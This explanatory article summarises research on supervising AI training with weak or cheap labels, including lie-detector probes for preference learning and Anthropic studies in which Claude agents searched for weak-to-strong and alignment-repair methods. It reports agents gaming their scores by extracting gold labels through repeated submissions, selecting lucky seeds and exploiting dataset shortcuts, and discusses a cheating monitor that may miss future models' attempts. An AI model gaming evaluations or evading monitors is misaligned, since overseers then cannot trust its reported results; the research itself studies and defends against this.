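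Assigning questions to the most relevant experts could cause the same problem. A hospital would send a patient with chest pain to a cardiologist, so cardiologists would rule out heart disease mostly in cases where it seemed plausible. Random assignment avoids this, but specialists then spend much of their time on cases clearly outside their field.

Experts' mistakes can also distort the accuracy estimate. In the four-answer example, suppose an expert whose field contains the answer fails to recognise it 10% of the time. About 3% of the complementary labels then rule out the correct answer. If those mistakes are unrelated to the system's, q rises from 0.10 to about 0.12 and the estimated accuracy falls from 70% to 64%. Yin and colleagues point to existing methods for noisy or biased complementary labels but don't test them.

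Full and complementary labels have to come from the same mixture of questions to be combined. If experts give full labels mainly on easy questions and rule out answers mainly on hard ones, the combined estimate does not describe either set of questions.

The method also needs a list of possible answers, exactly one of which is right. Yin and colleagues suggest that some open-ended problems can be put in this form. If an online service fails, for instance, the engineers responsible for each component can say whether their component is at fault. This wouldn't work for the fuzzy research tasks that Bowkis and colleagues describe, where experts may disagree about what a correct answer would be.

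### Lie detectors that decide which labels need an expert

Random assignment is useful for measuring accuracy, but in training it may be better to send experts the responses most likely to mislead a cheap judge. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) tests one method for finding these responses, called Scalable Oversight via Lie Detectors (SOLiD).

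The detector is a probe that reads a language model's activations halfway through its layers, at the end of a response. It learns from responses with gold labels of truthful or deceptive. The main dataset, DolusChat, has 65,000 examples, each with background information, a user's question, a truthful response and a deceptive one.

In one example, the assistant is helping an activist organise a protest against a technology company. According to the background, the company has obtained her personal data through an insecure wifi connection. When she asks how the preparations are going, a truthful response mentions the leak, while a deceptive one omits it and praises her speakers and media coverage.

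The method uses the detector when labelling preference pairs:

1. The detector scores each response and flags those above a chosen threshold.
2. An expensive labeller judges the flagged responses, and a cheap one judges the rest.
3. Their scores determine which response in each pair counts as better.
4. Reward-model training and reinforcement learning then proceed as usual.

Hollinsworth and colleagues simulated both labellers with fixed scores. A truthful response gets 1, whether or not the detector flags it. A deceptive response gets −1 if the detector flags it. If the detector doesn't flag it, it gets 2, because the cheap labeller is easily fooled. The Bradley–Terry model turns these scores into choices, so a deceptive response beats a truthful one with probability σ(2 − 1), or 73%, if it is unflagged, and σ(−1 − 1), or 12%, if it is flagged.

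Without a detector, the lie would therefore be preferred in 73% of pairs. With a detector that catches 90% of lies, that falls to 0.9 × 12% + 0.1 × 73%, or about 18%. Even if the detector caught every lie, the figure would be 12%, because the simulated expert also makes mistakes. If the detector misses many lies, training can favour the kind it misses, so Hollinsworth and colleagues use it only for labelling and limit how far the language model can move from its starting point.

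### Results by model size

An earlier study of the method, *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025), tested models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The results varied too much to show a trend, though deception was low at every size when the detector caught more than 90% of lies. Hollinsworth and colleagues extended the range to 405 billion parameters using Meta's Llama 3 models.

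Their main measure is the share of the trained model's responses that are deceptive and escape the detector. When the detector used in labelling caught 99% of lies, this share fell from 34% for the smallest model to 14% for the largest. The trend was reliable when the detector caught at least 80% of lies. Alibaba's Qwen models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, showed a similar but less regular trend.

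At least two things could explain the improvement. The detectors got better with model size, since larger models seem to represent truthful and deceptive responses more distinctly. Larger models were also less deceptive after the first round of fine-tuning, before reinforcement learning began. In a statistical analysis, a model's deceptiveness at that point and the reward model's preference for undetected lies generally had similar effects on the final result. At lower detection rates, larger reward models learned that preference more fully, so the trend might have been less favourable if larger models hadn't started out less deceptive.

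The exact figures are uncertain because GPT-4o classified the responses as deceptive or not, and few experiments used the largest model. GPT-4o agreed with human labels 86% of the time, so its errors could be as large as the 14% it was measuring. The downward trend is more reliable than any single percentage because GPT-4o judged every model.

### Removing the expert from labelling

Another version, SOLiD-Defer, gives every flagged response a score of −1, so labelling needs no experts once the detector exists. Both versions ended with roughly 10–20% undetected deception when the detector caught at least 90% of lies.

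The cheaper version penalises honest responses that the detector wrongly flags. A flagged honest response scores −1, so it has only an even chance against a flagged lie and loses to an unflagged lie 95% of the time. Even with many false alarms, though, most of the labels can still favour honesty. If the detector flags 99% of lies and, independently, half of all honest responses, lies win about 31% of the pairs, compared with about 12% when false alarms are rare. This may explain why the cheaper version still worked in one test where a detector trained on other data wrongly flagged up to about half of honest responses. In its summary, FAR.AI nevertheless advises using it only when false alarms are rare.

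### A detector trained on different data

The detector depends on gold labels, which a developer may not have for the responses it has to check. Hollinsworth and colleagues therefore trained detectors on two other datasets, MASK and TrueFalseFacts, and tested them on DolusChat. MASK has 1,000 examples in which a model is under pressure to lie, and TrueFalseFacts has 612 simple statements, half of them false. The table shows how many honest responses the detectors flagged when they caught 90% of lies.

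| Detector's training data | Llama, 70 billion parameters | Qwen, 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| DolusChat | 0.3% | 1.9% |
| MASK | 3.7% | 43–67% |
| TrueFalseFacts | 14% | – |

The final models were about as honest with the MASK and TrueFalseFacts detectors as with the DolusChat one, so the main drawback of the shift is extra work for experts. If 50 of 1,000 responses were deceptive, the Qwen detector trained on DolusChat would send experts 45 of the lies and about 18 honest responses, 63 in all. If trained on MASK, it would send at least 450 responses. The experiments don't show this difference directly, because every pair contained one truthful and one deceptive response, whereas lies may be rare in ordinary preference data.

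Changing the source of the responses caused similar problems. When set to catch nearly all lies, a detector trained on text from other sources, mostly leading AI models, wrongly flagged more than half of the honest responses written by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Training the detector on the Llama model's own responses largely solved this. Hollinsworth and colleagues advise developers to match the detector's training data to the responses it will check, and consider this more important than any other choice.

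In DolusChat, anyone who reads the background information can identify the lie. An ordinary language model could therefore do the detector's job by reading the text, and the study doesn't show whether the detector would catch lies about information that only the model has. A developer who trains a detector on other data still has to choose its threshold. To find the threshold that catches 90% of lies on the target, they need some target responses that they already know to be lies.

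## AI agents searching for better weak-supervision methods

People devised and tuned all the methods described so far. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, published by Anthropic in April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine AI agents, all copies of Claude Opus 4.6, to look for better methods of weak-to-strong training.

### Nine agents and one score

The weak supervisor was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was Qwen3-4B. The main task was to choose the better of two chat responses. Training pairs came from the HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 datasets. The test was partly out of distribution because it combined new pairs from those datasets with pairs from the reward-model benchmarks RM-Bench and RewardBench 2.

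Each agent worked in its own isolated computing environment and shared findings and code with the others. Wen and colleagues removed all gold labels from these environments. To score a method, an agent sent its predictions for the test pairs to a server, which returned the performance gap recovered (PGR).

Two of the researchers had first spent seven days tuning four existing methods, including training only on the weak labels the supervisor was confident about. Their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five more days, so the student was almost as accurate as one trained on gold labels. The search took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

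The comparison was unequal because the researchers were tuning four known methods, while the agents started with working code for those methods and could invent new ones.

Each agent also received a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as reweighting the training data. Anthropic reports that without these starting points, the agents soon settled on a few similar ideas, and their best PGR was a little under three times the researchers' result. In early trials, making the agents follow a fixed sequence of research steps also gave worse results.

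Wen and colleagues describe five of the methods, though not the one that scored 0.97:

| Method | What it does with the weak labels | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| CCS with evolution strategy | Favours examples where a contrast-consistent search probe agrees with the label, then trains the student to give the same verdict when the responses swap places | 0.93 |
| EM posterior | Estimates how often the supervisor errs on each kind of pair, and corrects its labels | 0.78 |
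| Overlap density | Keeps the half of the labels that best fit the strong model's internal representations | 0.75 |
| MDL curriculum | Trains first on the labels the supervisor is most confident about, then on all of them | 0.68 |
| Epiplexity | Softens the labels on examples that the student learns least from | 0.62 |

The fourth method is close to one of the researchers' baselines. It adds a second round of training on all the examples, at half the learning rate, yet its PGR is about three times the researchers' best result. The second round may help that much, but some of the difference could come from the agents' many chances to check their scores.

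### Correcting a weak label by Bayes' rule

The expectation–maximisation (EM) posterior method treats the true label as unknown and the supervisor's label as imperfect evidence about it. EM alternates between estimating hidden values and refitting the model that depends on them.

1. Before any training, ask the strong model which response is better, using several differently worded prompts and both orders of the responses. Each time, record the margin, which is the log probability of choosing A minus that of choosing B.
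2. For each pair, note the supervisor's confidence, the average margin, how much the margins vary, and whether they agree with the weak label.
3. Use these features to estimate how often the supervisor errs on pairs of this kind. The method chooses the error rates that make the observed weak labels most probable, without any gold labels.
4. Combine the strong model's opinion with the weak label by Bayes' rule to get a corrected probability that A is better. Adjust these probabilities so that they are sharper where the evidence is strong and softer where it is weak.
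5. Train the student on the corrected probabilities. Then use the student's predictions to re-estimate the error rates and correct the labels again. Do this twice.

Suppose the supervisor labels B as better, but the strong model's margins give A an 80% chance. On pairs like this one, the supervisor is estimated to choose B 70% of the time when B is better and 35% of the time when A is better. Bayes' rule then gives

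P(A is better | label is B) = (0.80 × 0.35) / (0.80 × 0.35 + 0.20 × 0.70) = 0.28 / 0.42 ≈ 0.67

The strong model's odds are 4 to 1 for A, and the label's odds are 2 to 1 for B. Combining them gives odds of 2 to 1 for A, so the method turns a label for B into a 67% probability for A.

The label would stay B if the supervisor were more reliable. If it chose B 90% of the time when B was better and 10% of the time when A was better, the probability that A is better would be 0.08/0.26, or 31%. The label would also stay B if the strong model only slightly preferred A. If the strong model gave A a 55% chance and the supervisor had its original error rates, the corrected probability for A would be 38%.

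The method has no gold labels to show which model is wrong when the two disagree. If the strong model consistently favours long answers, for example, the method may treat the disagreements as the supervisor's errors and overrule correct labels. The confidence loss has a similar weakness.

### Results on maths, code and Claude Sonnet 4

Wen and colleagues tested whether two of the agents' methods also worked for judging maths solutions and computer programs. They could retune a method's settings for the new task but not add or remove parts. Anthropic reports that the best method had a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, which was still twice the best human-tuned result for code. The second method reached 0.75 on maths but made performance worse on code. It relies heavily on the judgements the strong model makes before training, which were much less accurate for code.

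The researchers also tried the EM posterior method on Claude Sonnet 4, a far larger model, using Anthropic's production training system and a dataset of preferences about helpfulness. The best version scored 0.5 points higher on held-out data, which was within the noise.

Accounts of this test differ about which method was tested. Anthropic's summary says it was the agents' most effective method, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* repeats this. The technical report says it was the EM posterior, which had a PGR of 0.78. The result is therefore not evidence that the method that scored 0.97 fails on a production model, and neither Anthropic account reports a separate production test of that method.

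Wen and colleagues attribute the failure to weak margins. When they asked Sonnet 4's base model to choose A or B, its preferences were too slight to correct many labels, as in the 55% example above. They suspect that asking for an immediate one-letter choice failed to draw out what the model knew, and that letting it reason first might have produced stronger preferences. They also say that the agents' methods tend to exploit features of the models and datasets the agents used to find them.

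### What unlimited scoring does to the result

The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this turned the test set into a validation set, which is data used to choose between methods. The best score on such a set overstates how well the chosen method will do on new examples.

In an extreme case, an agent trained a model with many random seeds, kept the one with the best score, used it to help train the next generation, and repeated the process. Suppose, for illustration, that the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling model scores 70%, and luck on the test questions gives equally good students' scores a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. The best of 100 students would then score about 2.5 points above their average, which would add 0.25 to PGR without any improvement in the method. The published results don't show how much of the 0.97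 comes from selection.

An agent could also extract gold labels directly. In this example, if the test has 1,000 pairs, changing one answer from A to B raises or lowers PGR by 0.01, which reveals the correct answer. Some agents did this for the five test examples they were least sure about. Submission limits stopped such tricks only when they were very strict, such as ten submissions over hundreds of hours.

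The maths and code datasets also contained shortcuts. The most common answer to a maths problem was usually correct, so one agent ignored the weak supervisor and told the student to choose that answer. In the code dataset, agents could work out which programs came from the same language model and which models tended to be right, or they could run the programs. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified entries that used these hacks. Wen and colleagues hadn't predicted any of them, and attempts to block them led to new ones.

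Because of these shortcuts, the researchers ran the main search on the chat data, which was harder to exploit, and kept maths and code for testing transfer. They found that shortcuts in the maths and code data also worked on the out-of-distribution test sets, so a good score on harder problems of the same kind doesn't rule out shortcuts. Wen and colleagues recommend testing on entirely new datasets, as they did with their two transferred methods.

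### Why the search needs gold labels

The student trains without gold labels, but the search for its training method depends on them. Computing PGR requires a ceiling model trained on gold labels and a test set with known answers. Whenever an agent chose between ideas by their scores, it used information from those answers.

A developer therefore couldn't run this search on a behaviour that nobody can judge. They could run it on behaviours with gold labels and apply the winning method to the rest, but they would have to assume that the method carries over, and the results on code and on Sonnet 4 show that it may not.

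Anthropic hopes that a sufficiently general weak-to-strong method could eventually train agents to evaluate research that has no clear score. Bowkis and colleagues cite the April experiment as an example of early automated research, in which agents optimise a metric while people still decide whether the agents are gaming it and whether the results will generalise. They expect agents to take over more of those decisions later, and warn that agents that share weights and training data may make the same mistakes.

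### Ten specified failures, with hidden tests

A second Anthropic study, published in August 2026, tested agents on a different problem with stronger safeguards. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 retrain small open models to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as sycophancy and deception. The study didn't use a weak supervisor. The agents also couldn't use a stronger model's answers as training data, so most of their methods relied partly on the small model's own outputs.

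Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours, and each method could train the model for about 30 minutes. The agents tried to improve three to five public benchmarks at once. For each benchmark, the study measured the share of the gap closed:

gap closed = (score after training − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

This resembles PGR, except that its upper limit is a perfect score instead of a ceiling model's accuracy. The overall score is the geometric mean across benchmarks. If a method closes 80%, 50% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks, its score is the cube root of 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 34%, compared with an ordinary average of 47%. A method that makes no progress on one benchmark scores zero overall, so an agent can't succeed by improving only on the easiest one.

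The agents submitted trained models instead of predictions, and the server tested the models on questions the agents never saw. This prevented agents from extracting labels by changing one answer at a time. Before training, another copy of Claude read each method's code and rejected any method that used benchmark data or a stronger model's outputs.

Chen and colleagues also kept one benchmark for each failure completely hidden from the agents and tried the methods on larger models. The table shows half of the failures.

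| Failure | Gap closed on the agents' benchmarks | Hidden benchmark | Size of larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96% | Text-adventure games that reward unethical choices | 2× |
| Deception | 82% | New kinds of incentive to deceive | 4.5× |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | 79% | An agent that uses software tools | 2× |
| Power seeking | 41% | Different games from a benchmark the agents had used | 4.7× |
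| Sycophancy | 26% | Longer conversations with a persistent user | 2× |

For all ten failures, the best-scoring method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark, and the gains held on larger models. However, some hidden benchmarks were much more similar than others to the ones the agents were optimising. For power seeking and privacy, each hidden benchmark was a different part of a benchmark the agents were already optimising.

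From the leading methods, the researchers picked the one with the best hidden-benchmark score to test on larger models. They then tested the chosen methods with Petri, an open-source tool in which one language model invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour and a judge rates the responses. The chosen methods did better than the untrained models for almost every type of failure and conversation length. The researchers did not use Petri to choose the methods, so this test is the least biased by selection.

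### One benchmark wasn't enough

Chen and colleagues also ran searches in which the agents saw only one benchmark. For prompt injection, the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. It closed 2.0% of the gap on one of the two other benchmarks normally used in the search, and made the model worse on the other (−11.9%).

They repeated this for jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, with three teams, each using a different benchmark. All three teams improved on their own benchmark, but their winning methods made almost no difference, on average, to scores on benchmarks the teams hadn't used. As with reward models trained on narrow data, a good score on the familiar task did not show that a method would work on others.

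Even with several benchmarks, higher scores stopped indicating better methods beyond a certain point. On deception, the untrained model had a Petri score of 7.5 out of 10, where lower is safer. A method from the middle of the agents' ranking reduced this to 5.4, and the winning method reduced it to 5.7. On prompt injection, the middle method achieved nearly all of the winner's improvement. Chen and colleagues checked only four methods for each failure, so they don't claim that gains always level off.

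Each method also had to pass tests of maths, general knowledge and following instructions. At these sample sizes, a method failed a test only if its score dropped by more than roughly 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following scores fell in all ten reported models, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, but all ten passed. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, another version of the paper, claims only that the methods "largely" preserve capability.

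The agents also outscored 28 safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours to propose a method. But the researchers couldn't test and revise their proposals, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison.

### Repairing an early version of Claude Opus 4.8

For a test at frontier scale, Chen and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. This version had received some initial alignment training but not most of Anthropic's usual programme. Sonnet 5 had to reduce all ten failures together and could change only the training data.

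The agent tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one used about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Anthropic calls this roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production alignment procedure. That comparison overstates the agent's advantage, because the production procedure has to cover far more than the ten measured failures.

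A Petri audit guided the search instead of public benchmarks, and the 65% is a score on that same audit. It is therefore weaker evidence of generalisation than the Petri results for the small models, which were audited only after the search. The researchers didn't test whether the improvement would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

The agent's solutions also had to avoid making the model more likely to refuse harmless requests or to recognise that it was being tested. The first condition mattered in a similar search on an open model with 32 billion parameters. Without it, the search would have chosen the highest-scoring submission, which scored 48, compared with 22 for the best accepted one, but refused too many harmless requests.

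### Who checked the results

Neither study reports replication by an outside group. The hidden benchmarks in the August study were independent of the agents' search, but Chen and colleagues chose them and ran the tests themselves. In the main experiments, Claude models also approved the agents' code, ran and judged the Petri audits, and looked for cheating.

The cheating monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, none of which were among the reported methods. In 26 of these cases, an agent had resubmitted the same model, hoping to score higher by chance. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its written reasoning, but warns that this may not hold for future models.

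An outside company, Surge AI, recruited the 28 human researchers and had a second expert review each proposal, which gave that part of the study some external checking. Anthropic has published the code for both studies. Other groups can repeat the experiments on open models, but they would need Anthropic's cooperation to repeat those on Sonnet 4 and the early version of Opus 4.8.
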